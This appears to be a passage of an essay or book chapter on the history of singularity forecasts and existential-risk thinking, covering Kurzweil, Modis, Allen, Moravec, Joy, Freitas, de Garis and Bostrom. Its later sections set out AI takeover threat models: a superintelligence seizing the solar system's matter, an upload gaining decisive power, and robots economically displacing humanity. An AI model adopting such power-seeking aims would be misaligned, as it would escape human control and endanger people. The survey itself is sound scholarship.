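Kurzweil agreed with Moravec's critics that fast hardware would not be enough. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) expected the software to come from studying the brain. The resolution of brain scans was roughly doubling every year, and researchers already had models or simulations of a couple of dozen brain regions, including the cerebellum, which contains more than half of the brain's neurons. He thought it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. Engineers would then use the brain's methods in their own designs, without having to copy any particular person's brain, and reach human-level AI by the end of that decade.

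In his book, Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges could not tell it from a person in conversation. He had a $20,000 bet on it with Mitchell Kapor, a computing pioneer. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reported neuroscientists' and AI researchers' objection that nobody had more than the faintest idea how to do any of this.

They had a point, because 2029 doesn't follow from the hardware curve. On that curve, a brain's worth of computing costs $1,000 in 2023, and Kurzweil more often gave that date as "around 2020". He allowed the remaining years for software, but had no equation for how long it would take. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of his reasoning by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, notes that he argued software would develop fast in some sense, but never measured this in years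 or compared it with the progress of hardware. Yearly doublings in scan resolution give neuroscientists more data, but to get a date from them, one would have to know how much data it takes to understand a brain, and whether more data is what neuroscientists lack.

### How he reached 2045

AI Impacts also reconstructed the later date, which rests on a comparison between computers and the whole human race:

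1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations a second.
2. The world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing by 2030, which is 10⁹ purchases of $1,000.
3. Each year's new computers will therefore add at least 10¹⁷ × 10⁹ = 10²⁶ calculations a second.
4. Ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each also come to 10²⁶. So by the early 2030s, one year's new machines match all living people.
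5. Kurzweil did not think this would be a profound enough change to count as the singularity.
6. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, and one year's new machines will have a billion times the computing power of all human brains. He thought that this would be profound enough.

AI Impacts objected that nothing in the argument singles out 2045. If the new machines of the early 2030s equal the whole of humanity, it is hard to see why they would not already be disruptive. The date when new machines exceed humanity by a factor of a billion makes sense only as an upper bound on when the disruption happens. One can work out the dates for other thresholds from Kurzweil's own curve and his figure of a trillion dollars a year.

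| One year's new computers, compared with all human brains | $1,000 must buy | Year on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10¹⁷ | 2026 |
| A thousand times | 10²⁰ | 2034 |
| A million times | 10²³ | 2042 |
| A billion times | 10²⁶ | 2049 |
| A trillion times | 10²⁹ | 2055 |

The table doesn't give 2045 for a factor of a billion either, since its ratio for that year is about 24 million. Kurzweil's own dates for when $1,000 of computing will match all human brains also vary. One chapter of the book gives the mid-2040s, its appendix gives 2049, and his Scientific American article *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008) gives 2055. The publisher's summary of his later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps 2045 but ties it to people enhancing their own intelligence a millionfold.

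AI Impacts also found smaller gaps, such as Kurzweil's comparison of the computers built in one year with all living brains, when he should have counted all the computers in use. This probably makes little difference if machines last only a few years. A more serious difficulty is the sixteen-year gap between human-level machines in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. Kurzweil wrote that a computer that reaches human-level intelligence will "necessarily soar past it", because machines can share what they learn and work much faster than neurons. He also expected them to redesign themselves in ever quicker cycles. On Good's argument, the runaway should begin soon after the first such machine, regardless of how much computing $1,000 buys. By dating the singularity from the hardware curve, Kurzweil in effect assumed that self-improving machines would keep to the trend that human engineers had set.

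### Modis and the S-curve

The physicist Theodore Modis supplied some of Kurzweil's data but rejected his conclusion. To show that acceleration is much older than computers, Kurzweil plotted events from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. One axis showed how long ago each event happened and the other showed the time until the next event, both on logarithmic scales, and the points fell near a straight line. To guard against the suspicion that he had picked events to fit the line, he plotted fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and got the same pattern. He also used 28 "canonical milestones" that Modis had distilled from similar lists.

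Fifteen lists are better than one, but they share a bias that could produce the line by itself. The compilers all lived at about the same time and knew far more about recent centuries than about remote ages. Anyone who divides history more finely as it approaches their own day will get a chart like this. The line also implies that each gap is roughly a fixed fraction of the event's distance from the present, which would implausibly require an endless series of milestones just before the date of the chart.

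Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, reviewed Kurzweil's book for the journal *Technological Forecasting & Social Change*. Modis called it one of the most serious publications on the subject, but also "para-science", because writers on the singularity neglected to define their terms precisely, check their data meticulously or estimate their uncertainties. He thought that change was following an S-curve. The usual formula for one is the logistic function

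y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where *L* is the ceiling, *k* sets the speed of growth and t₀ is the date of the halfway point. Well below the ceiling, this is almost the same as exponential growth. Even at a tenth of the ceiling, the logistic curve is only 10% lower than the exponential, so rough data from the early part can't show which curve one is on.

The exponential curve and the S-curve diverge later. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2013) calculated that exponential change would require more milestones in 2025 than in the entire twentieth century. If he was right about the S-curve, the rate of change was about to decline, and the baby-boom generation would see more change than any generation before or after it.

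Kurzweil had already answered this objection by arguing that a new S-curve takes over when an old one flattens. Modis (2011), in *There will be no singularity*, agreed that S-curves follow one another but said that periods of slow growth separate them. Kurzweil had noticed small pauses of this kind in his own charts of communications technology, so they disagree about how long the pauses last. For computing power per dollar, the evidence favors Kurzweil, because no pause in the twentieth century was long enough to break the trend.

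Milestones are harder to judge. Modis, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, revisited the question with about twenty more years of data. On the exponential curve, new milestones were due in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none. The logistic curve put the next one at around 2033, perhaps a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. The missing milestones count somewhat in his favour, but he also decided what qualified as a milestone, and somebody else might have counted the advances in machine learning during the 2010s.

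### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves accepted that a singularity might happen one day but thought it would be "a very long time coming". Their criticism focused on software. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they saw three possible sources for the software of a human-level machine: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent that engineers build from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would require brain science to accelerate massively, but they expected it to slow down.

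They called the obstacle the "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that the closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find, so understanding its structure is "getting harder as we learn more". Even a complete map of the brain's wiring would not be enough. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeated their analogy that someone could draw a bird's entire anatomy without knowing how it flies.

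Allen and Greaves in effect rejected the assumption in Kurzweil's model that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. They thought that each further step in understanding the brain takes more effort than the last, and Kurzweil's equations do not account for this increasing difficulty.

In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and had apparently not read the book whose title he was parodying. The complaint is fair as a matter of courtesy, but the essay already contained the plan to reverse-engineer the brain. On the substance, Kurzweil argued that the brain's design must be far simpler than the finished brain looks. The genome contains that design and is much too small to describe every circuit separately, so much of the brain must consist of repeated patterns. In the book, he had pointed out that the genetic difference between chimpanzees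 and humans is only a few hundred thousand bytes.

Kurzweil also attributed his critics' doubts to "scientist's pessimism", the tendency of people working on the details of a hard problem to underestimate the tools they will have later. In 1990, biochemists had just spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and sceptics thought the rest would take a century, but the project finished in about fifteen years.

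The genome argument limits how much scientists would have to discover, but it doesn't make the discovery easy. A short set of instructions can be very hard to work out from its results, particularly when the brain also changes itself by learning. The comparison with sequencing is weaker still, because biochemists in 1990 knew how to sequence DNA and needed to do it faster, whereas neuroscientists in 2011 had no procedure for understanding a brain, so faster machines alone would not be enough.

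Still, the complexity brake would delay human-level AI only if engineers had to understand the brain first. Modern AI came closer to the third route on Allen and Greaves's list, which was to build AI from scratch. Kurzweil, like Bostrom, had expected the decisive progress to come from neuroscience.

### Why Kurzweil was an optimist

Kurzweil was hopeful, but he did not think that the singularity was safe. In 2001 he wrote that progress would "literally get out of our control", and that people would lose the illusion that they could always pull the plug. In the book he called the coming period "neither utopian nor dystopian" and said that it would also increase people's power to act on their destructive inclinations. He regarded engineered viruses as an existential threat that was already present.

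Kurzweil was confident partly because the curves were smooth. The Second World War, which by his figure killed fifty million people, had no effect on the growth of information technology, and neither did the Depression. That steady growth is encouraging about the technology, but it doesn't measure the human losses. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought superintelligent AI and uploading were possible within a century but less likely than enthusiasts supposed. He added that people would still need to deal with war, poverty, disease and climate change despite such prospects.

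A more important reason was that Kurzweil did not expect machines to become a rival species. He predicted that robots the size of blood cells would enter the brain and link it to computers, and that by the 2030s most human thinking would be nonbiological. He thought civilisation would remain human because the new intelligence would derive from the design of the human brain. The superior minds would be "transcendent servants" to people who chose to stay unenhanced, since looking after these people would take only a trivial share of the minds' power.

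This argument shows that such minds could be kind without giving up much, but it gives little reason to think that they would be. The claim of kinship also depends on how engineers build the first human-level machines. A system designed from scratch might have no human motives, and the merger would have to happen before that system became powerful enough to do without people.

Kurzweil also thought that people had no safer course. He argued that giving up dangerous technologies, as the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed, would deprive humanity of their benefits and drive the work underground, where responsible scientists could not get the tools to build defences. He preferred to spend much more on defence, including a crash programme that could quickly sequence a new virus and produce a treatment. He expected each new technology to protect people from the one before. Nanotechnology would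 provide a complete defence against viruses, and strong AI, his term for AI at the human level, would do the same against self-replicating nanotechnology.

In Kurzweil's published question-and-answer piece, the questioner asked what would protect people from a pathological AI, and Kurzweil replied that it "would have to be a yet more intelligent AI". The questioner compared this to the story of a universe that rests on a turtle, which stands on another turtle, and so on. Kurzweil said that history shows that the more intelligent civilisation prevails, and referred readers to a chapter of his book for his strategy against unfriendly AI. But if the more intelligent side always wins, people are safe only while the most intelligent system is on their side, and there is no more intelligent system to keep it there.

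## Warnings about robots, 1998 to 2005

Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines, so that civilisation would remain human. Moravec made similar forecasts about hardware but expected robots to replace us. He argued in *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* that they could do so through ordinary competition, without malice.

### Priced out of existence

Moravec started with biology, in a passage that Joy (2000) quoted in *Why the future doesn't need us*. Ten million years ago, sea separated the Americas and marsupials filled the southern continent. When the isthmus of Panama rose, placental mammals came down from the north with slightly better metabolisms, nervous systems and reproductive systems. Within a few thousand years they had displaced almost all the southern marsupials. Moravec thought superior robots would do the same to humans in a completely free market:

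1. Robotic industries compete with one another for matter, energy and space.
2. Their bids drive the price of these things beyond what humans can pay.
3. Humans can no longer afford the necessities of life, and die out.

An economist might reply that people can always trade with somebody who is better at everything, as long as they specialise in what they do least badly. That guarantees them some wage, but not one they can live on. If a robot will do a job for a dollar a day, nobody will pay a person much more, and the land that grows the person's food may be worth more as a site for a factory. People who own land or shares in robot companies are in a different position, since the same prices would make them rich. The argument is therefore mainly about people who live by their work. (The marsupials had no land to let.)

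Moravec thought there was "probably some breathing room", because governments interfere with markets and could tax the robots' output to support people in style, perhaps for a long while. He also wanted laws requiring the robot industries to be "nice", and described keeping their cooperation as humanity's main job in the twenty-first century. But taxes and laws protect people only while governments can enforce them against companies smarter than any inspector. His remedy for poverty depends on people keeping control of the machines, and he did not expect that control to last.

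*The Futurist* (1999) reported that Moravec expected machines to reach human intelligence around 2040, by which time they would have taken over research, engineering, marketing and executive decisions. People might end up living like animals in a nature reserve, or as pets. In *Rise of the Robots*, he said that robot brains would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. Both dates are later than 2030, when he thought a $1,000 computer would have the power of a brain.

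### Joy's essay

Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, and had done much of the work on the Berkeley version of Unix. His alarm began in a hotel bar at a conference in the autumn of 1998. He was sitting with Searle when Kurzweil came over, and Searle and Kurzweil resumed an argument from their panel. Kurzweil said that people would become robots or fuse with them, and Searle answered that this couldn't happen because robots couldn't be conscious. This didn't reassure Joy, since a machine doesn't have to be conscious to take somebody's place.

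Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and one passage troubled him most. It described people leaving more and more decisions to machines because machines made better ones. Eventually society would be too complicated for people to run, and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". If a small elite kept control instead, it would no longer need everybody else. Joy learned on the next page that the writer was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy considered him criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

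Bill Joy flew to Los Angeles to ask Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer whose judgement he trusted. Hillis said that humans would merge with robots gradually and would get used to the changes. He may well be right about that, but it does not answer Kaczynski's scenario, in which people also give way to machines gradually and get used to each step.

Joy's essay, published in the magazine *Wired* in April 2000, dealt with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR). He thought self-replication made all three more dangerous than earlier inventions, because one robot or engineered microbe can become many, while a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had also needed rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had tended to need large-scale work. With GNR, he thought, a small group would need only knowledge, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled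 mass destruction". He expected the knowledge to spread because companies were developing these technologies for profit.

Until 1999 Joy had thought chips might stop improving in about 2010. Then a physicist, Brosl Hasslacher, told him that circuits made of single molecules were now practical. Joy concluded that computers could improve for another thirty years and be a million times as powerful by 2030, which would require their power to double about every eighteen months. He thought an intelligent robot might be possible by then, and that from there it was "only a small step" to a robot species that made evolved copies of itself.

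Joy gave no reason to think that the software would be ready, which is odd because he had spent twenty years trying to make ordinary software reliable and did not think he had succeeded. He did use that experience to argue that people overestimate their ability to design things, so a future full of intelligent robots would probably not go as planned.

Joy also cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Joy gave no period for either estimate. Both cover all dangers together, so readers can learn little from them about the risk from robots.

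### Three different dangers

Joy moved freely between Moravec's economic argument, self-replication and the idea of a superior species. These are separate dangers, and protection against one may not work against another.

| Danger | What has to happen | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Economic displacement | Machines do most work for less than it costs a person to live | Taxes, or wide ownership of the machines |
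| Runaway self-replication | Something copies itself in the wild faster than people can destroy it | Designs that cannot copy themselves outdoors, and constant monitoring |
| Hostile superior intelligence | A machine able to outwit people has aims that conflict with theirs | Control over its aims, or a decision not to build it |

A runaway replicator needs no more intelligence than a bacterium, and a superintelligence might be dangerous without copying itself. Joy's "robot species" would be both intelligent and numerous, but he wrote far more about replication than about intelligence. He quoted the historian George Dyson's suspicion that nature is on the side of the machines, and predicted that the robots "would in no sense be our children". He did not explain why the robots' aims would conflict with ours. Most replies to him were also about replication.

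### Giving up knowledge

Joy considered two ways to avoid the dangers and rejected both. People might escape into space, but most would have to stay behind, and the same dangers might follow those who left. Engineers might build shields, such as the nanotechnological immune system that Drexler had proposed for the biosphere, but Joy feared that this system would attack the biosphere itself, as in an autoimmune disease.

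Joy therefore proposed "relinquishment", in which people would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the international convention of 1972. The reasoning behind that decision was that these weapons take enormous effort to invent but are easy to copy, so a country that invents them helps its enemies obtain them. For genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR), Joy wanted scientists to swear something like a Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it. He also wanted inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale.

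The precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme. The treaty also covered a technology few companies wanted. Joy himself admitted that GNR would be harder, because commercial and military work look alike and companies guard their secrets.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, defended Joy against people who thought the dangers were impossible, but rejected Joy's remedy. He thought nobody could give up nanotechnology as a field, because miniaturisation in many separate projects was leading to it. To make the point, he too quoted Kaczynski, who had written that people can't get rid of the bad parts of technology and keep the good ones.

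Kurzweil's warning that a ban would drive research underground, into the hands of terrorists, depends on how much a small group can do. If the work needs big laboratories and thousands of specialists, a ban would stop most of it. If a few people can do it in a basement, Joy was right about the danger, and they might do it even without a ban. Kurzweil's stronger point is that a ban would hold back defences, which the nanotechnology researchers Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle also argued later in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*.

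Kurzweil did accept what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. Drexler's Foresight Institute had proposed that engineers never build devices that can replicate in a natural environment. Merkle had suggested a "broadcast architecture", in which a replicator doesn't carry its own instructions and has to fetch them from a secure central computer, so copying stops if the computer stops sending them. Rules like these give up very little and would prevent many accidents, but somebody who wanted a runaway replicator would ignore them.

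Kurzweil used computer viruses as a test case, since they replicate and people release them on purpose. He estimated their damage at much less than 0.1% of the benefit of computers and networks. Comparing damage with benefit is a fair way to judge a nuisance, but it doesn't work for extinction, because a single failure outweighs any number of good years. Kurzweil expected people to respond far more intensely to a deadly replicator, which is plausible if they have time to respond.

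Others were less patient with Joy. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), Max More complained that Joy was ignorant of those who had thought about these questions before him. According to the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, the MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos pointed out that we can't even agree whether cars have been good for society, so we can hardly judge inventions in advance. That is a good reason to doubt both Joy's list of what to give up and anyone who is sure that the inventions are safe.

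The essay had some political effect. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, credited it with introducing many watchdog groups to these dangers. One of them, ETC, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research. In 2002, Bostrom suggested a middle course of influencing the order in which technologies arrive.

### How fast could replicators spread?

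Joy's most vivid fear was "grey goo", in which tiny machines eat the living world to make more of themselves, perhaps after a laboratory accident. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) tried to work out how long this would take.

He imagined a single replicator of 70 million atoms, with a mass of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, that needs 100 seconds to build its own mass again. Living things contain enough carbon for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of such machines. With unlimited exponential growth, the time to use it all is

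t = 100 × ln(1.2 × 10¹⁵ / 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 7,600 seconds

or a little over two hours. Replicators drifting on the wind from one place would take about a month to cover the Earth, but an attacker could get round this by releasing them in many places.

Heat is a harder limit. Freitas estimated that rebuilding living matter into machines gives off about 100 million joules per kilogram, or 5 × 10²³ joules for all life on Earth. Spread over 20 months, this is about 10¹⁶ watts, or roughly 5% of incoming sunlight. The heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so 5% more power raises the Earth's by a little over 1%, or nearly 4°C. Freitas thought climatologists would notice this at once. Faster replicators would run hotter and be easier to spot.

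The result depends heavily on the energy figure. If the machines wasted only a thousandth as much energy, the final doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the world's water. Freitas knew of no design that efficient.

He also described "grey dust", machines that float in the air and replicate using sunlight and carbon dioxide. They would block 1% of sunlight after 1.85 days, when instruments could detect them, and all of it about three and a half hours later. As a defence, he proposed a fleet of non-replicating machines, launched from a million sites, that would spread a fine net around the planet and filter the air in about a day. The dust would grow much more slowly once the sky was dark, so the defenders could catch up, but people would have to build the fleet beforehand and keep monitoring the air. Although grey dust would give only a few hours' warning, Freitas concluded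 that every case he examined allowed early detection.

More reassuringly, Freitas argued that such a machine would need long and deliberate design, so it was very unlikely to arise by accident, though someone could still build one on purpose. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked him for bringing hard numbers to a vague debate but had several concerns about the paper. Another contributor to the discussion, in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, argued that better jet fighters and mass-produced nuclear weapons would come long before anyone could destroy the biosphere. Even if Freitas was right in every detail, he had not shown a safe path to nanotechnology.

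### Brown and Duguid on society's brakes

Joy wrote that people were entering the century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, who studied education and society at Berkeley, replied in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000) that he couldn't see the brakes because he was looking only at technology. They compared him to the forecasters of the 1950s who had promised a nuclear generator in every home. Protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties had slowed nuclear power almost to a halt. Genetically modified crops had looked just as unstoppable until consumers refused to buy them.

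Brown and Duguid also accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", meaning that they treat everything after the first step as trivial. One example was Joy's claim that it would be a small step from an intelligent robot to a robot species. In a longer version, *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) recalled that in 1974 experts had expected some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, when the real number was about 100. They added that anything that replicates depends on its surroundings, which people can change, and that artificial replicators in particular would start out weak and need carefully controlled conditions.

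The examples are good, but they involve products that companies sell openly and whose harms appear slowly enough for people to object. The economic displacement Moravec described would also give people time to object, because voters would see their wages fall over decades. Public pressure would not work on a terrorist with an engineered virus. Brown and Duguid accepted that such people might do terrible damage, but thought Joy greatly underestimated the gap between that damage and human extinction.

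Their argument about robots relied on what machines couldn't do. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was almost as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's common sense or command of language. At a conference at MIT in 2000, experts rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale from zero to five. The description of robots was reasonable for 2000, but the experts were rating a possibility in the distant future as well as the near future, and learning became the main strength of later AI systems.

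Brown and Duguid ended by hoping that Joy would be wrong because people had listened to him. If the disaster he warned of never comes, it will be hard to judge his warning, because he may have been mistaken or he may have helped prevent the disaster.

### A war over the machines

In *The Artilect War*, published as a book in 2005, Hugo de Garis described himself as the head of a group that designed "artificial brains" and said he was very worried about where such work would lead. He had been writing about this since 1989. He used "artilects", short for "artificial intellects", to mean machines trillions of trillions of times more capable than people. He expected the question of whether to build them to dominate world politics late in the twenty-first century. "Cosmists" would want to build them, "Terrans" would oppose it, and "Cyborgs" would want to become artilects themselves.

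De Garis expected the Terrans to reason that if artilects might exterminate humanity, killing the Cosmists first was the lesser evil. He expected the Cosmists to foresee this and arm themselves. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, he estimated that politics had killed about 200 million people in the twentieth century and extrapolated to billions of deaths, or "gigadeath", with the weapons of the late twenty-first century. He admitted that he was both a Cosmist and a Terran.

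The number has little support. This century will have on average about three times as many people as the last, so if political killing only kept pace with population, the total would be around 600 million. The rest of the number depends on assuming that deadlier weapons mean proportionately more deaths. The decades after 1945 are evidence against that assumption, because nuclear arsenals grew enormously and nobody used them in war.

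De Garis told Vice, in *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, that he rejected the "Terminator scenario" of humans against machines, because people would become alarmed before the machines got really smart. He thought war could break out without any artilects existing, if people believed that somebody was about to build one. He expected some people to be frightened enough to kill the builders, whereas Vinge had expected frightened governments to race to build the machine anyway.

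In the late 2000s Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, worried about armed robots that already existed. American forces were using remotely piloted aircraft in Iraq and Afghanistan, and military planners wanted future machines to do more of the work without an operator. Sharkey feared that these machines would choose their own targets without being able to tell a soldier from a civilian or judge whether an attack was worth the innocent deaths it would cause. He thought armed robots were dangerous because they had too little intelligence, whereas Moravec and de Garis feared machines far more intelligent than people. The robots Sharkey described could be dangerous without replicating or having goals of their own. In 2009 he and several colleagues founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control to press for limits on such weapons, a much narrower kind of relinquishment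 than Joy's.

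## Bostrom's 2002 paper and the concept of existential risk

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, began with the worst possible harm and asked what could cause it, whereas Joy, de Garis and Sharkey each considered what harm a particular kind of machine might do. Bostrom had presented an early version at a gathering of Drexler's Foresight Institute in April 2001, and he thanked Freitas and Hanson for comments and Joy for discussions.

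Writers had listed possible ends of the world before Bostrom, including Isaac Asimov in a 1979 book and Leslie in a 1996 one, though Bostrom complained that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about existential risk. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, still date existential risk studies as a unified field from Bostrom's paper, because he considered the dangers together and included some outcomes in which people survive. Hecker (2018), in *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, similarly argued that earlier warnings usually grew out of work on one danger, such as nuclear war, whereas Bostrom and his successors made extinction a subject in its own right.

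### Scope and intensity

Bostrom described the size of a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. Scope and intensity form a grid, which Bostrom filled with these examples:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
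| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

A terminal harm either kills its victims or permanently cripples their prospects, as a life sentence in prison does to one person. An existential risk threatens terminal harm to all of humanity. Bostrom defines it as a risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons would be horrible but endurable, because humanity could recover from it.

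Bostrom gave several reasons for treating existential risks as a separate category. People usually learn to handle dangers by trial and error, but an existential disaster would leave no chance to learn from the first error. Nobody has institutions or instincts shaped by such disasters. And protection against them benefits everyone, including those who don't pay for it, so markets will supply too little.

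Bostrom treats risk as relative to what people know at the time. He counts the first atomic explosion as the first man-made existential risk because some people then feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but they had to decide without being sure. Judging risk this way is sensible for making decisions, but it makes a list of dangers hard to shorten, since a danger stays on the list until somebody rules it out.

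### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes, with names partly inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper".

- In a *bang*, intelligent life goes extinct fairly suddenly, for example in a nuclear war.
- In a *crunch*, people survive but never become posthuman. A world government might use advanced surveillance to suppress new technology for ever.
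- In a *shriek*, some kind of posthuman world arises, but a very narrow and disappointing one. One upload, a mind transferred from a brain to a computer, might seize power and arrange everything to suit itself.
- In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually loses whatever made it valuable.

The whimper would result from evolution among uploads and machine minds, which would be very fast because they could copy themselves almost instantly. Those that spent resources on "hobbies", meaning anything that didn't help them compete, would lose ground to those that didn't. Play presumably evolved in humans because it was useful, but the useful activities of the future may not be ones we value, or even involve consciousness. Bostrom thought the only way to prevent this might be a "singleton", a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation, which could tax or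 restrain ruthless competitors. It could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. But a singleton with bad aims also causes several of his crunches and shrieks.

Three of the four classes depend on the idea that humanity ought to become posthuman. A civilisation that cured most diseases, kept the peace for a million years and left human nature unchanged would be a crunch by this definition, and therefore an existential disaster. Many people would call it a success, and later critics attacked the definition on this point. Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs and didn't want them to dominate the discussion. He left open whether a desirable future must also include most of the people alive today. By that stricter standard, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would be a disaster, because it would come too late for nearly all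 of them.

### Eleven ways to go extinct

Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction. He offered the order as a basis for discussion and attached no numbers to it.

1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear war
3. Shutdown of the simulation we are living in
4. Badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered disease
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology ("grey goo")
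7. Something unforeseen
8. Physics disasters, such as an accident with a particle accelerator
9. Natural disease
10. An asteroid or comet
11. Runaway global warming

Bostrom ranked nanotechnology first because a destructive replicator seemed considerably easier to build than a worldwide defence against it. Like Joy, he thought that building a replicator would take no rare materials or large factories. Freitas expected some early warning, but it would help only if the defence already existed. Bostrom included nuclear war because nobody could be sure that it wouldn't kill everyone, given its uncertain effects on the climate and the possibility of larger arsenals later.

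The third entry comes from Bostrom's own "simulation argument". Future civilisations might have enough computing power to run huge numbers of detailed simulations of their ancestors. If they did, simulated people would far outnumber the originals, and we should suspect that we are among them. If we are, whoever runs our simulation could switch it off. He admitted that this risk might look frivolous next to nuclear war but thought it would be dishonest to leave it out while nobody had refuted the argument.

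To illustrate the danger from superintelligence, Bostrom imagined people asking a machine to solve a mathematical problem. The machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom described the mistake as promoting a subgoal to a supergoal. People want the answer because it would be useful to them, but the programmers have made finding it the machine's final aim. The machine isn't hostile to anyone. It could even understand what the person wanted, but this wouldn't help unless it also aimed to act on that understanding. Bostrom stated his assumption that the machine's intelligence would give it the power to carry out such a plan. For a fuller analysis, he referred readers to Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI, a self-improving AI built so that its goals stay good for humans.

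Asteroid impacts come near the bottom of Bostrom's ranking because they are known to be rare. A body at least one kilometre across hits the Earth about once every half a million years, or about a 1 in 5,000 chance per century, and Bostrom thought that extinction would probably take a larger one. Any new technology with even a 1% chance of killing everyone this century would rank far above asteroids, so that part of the ranking doesn't depend on precise estimates, though the order among the new technologies is much less certain.

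### Where the singularity comes in

Bostrom called nuclear war and asteroids "mere preludes" to the existential risks of the twenty-first century. He thought most of the risk came from technologies that people expected but didn't yet have. On superintelligence, he relied largely on forecasts from the previous decade by Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil, and on his own paper on hardware. He cited Moravec again for the computing power that the simulation argument assumes. A reader who thinks these forecasts were far too early can still accept Bostrom's list of risks, but has less reason to expect them this century.

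The intelligence explosion supplies the route to a takeover. In Bostrom's story of the upload:

1. Someone transfers a human mind to a computer before anyone has built human-level AI.
2. Faster hardware and a tidier design make the upload smarter than other people.
3. It uses this intelligence to make itself smarter still, and each version is better at designing the next.
4. If this happens suddenly, one upload becomes superhuman while everybody else stays roughly where they were.
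5. It quickly invents technologies that nobody can match, and can stop others from uploading.

This is Good's argument with a person in place of the machine, and step 3 has the same gap. Step 4 adds that the improvement must be sudden. If it took decades, other uploads could catch up and no single one would rule.

Superintelligence is also a bigger part of Bostrom's case than its fourth place suggests. It appears among the shrieks twice more, once as a flawed machine that takes over without killing everyone and once as the tool of a small group that chooses its goals. On the other hand, he thought there was an extremely small chance of the disaster familiar from films, a conventional war between people and robots of about human ability. He suspected a "good-story bias", in which people find a scenario plausible because they have seen it on screen, while sudden extinction makes a dull film.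 (One upload outwitting the whole world would make a rather good one.)

### A one in four chance of disaster

Bostrom's subjective opinion was that setting the probability of an existential disaster below 25% "would be misguided", and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He described two ways to make such an estimate.

The direct way is to estimate the chance of each disaster and add them up. He gave only an order, so nobody can check his sum, but it doesn't take much to reach a quarter. Four independent dangers with a 7% chance each are enough:

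1 − 0.93⁴ ≈ 25%

However, the top four risks on Bostrom's list include a replicator that nobody knew how to build and a simulation that nobody can detect. A reader who gives those two almost no probability has to put nuclear war and superintelligence at more than 13% each, or assign the remaining probability to risks lower on the list.

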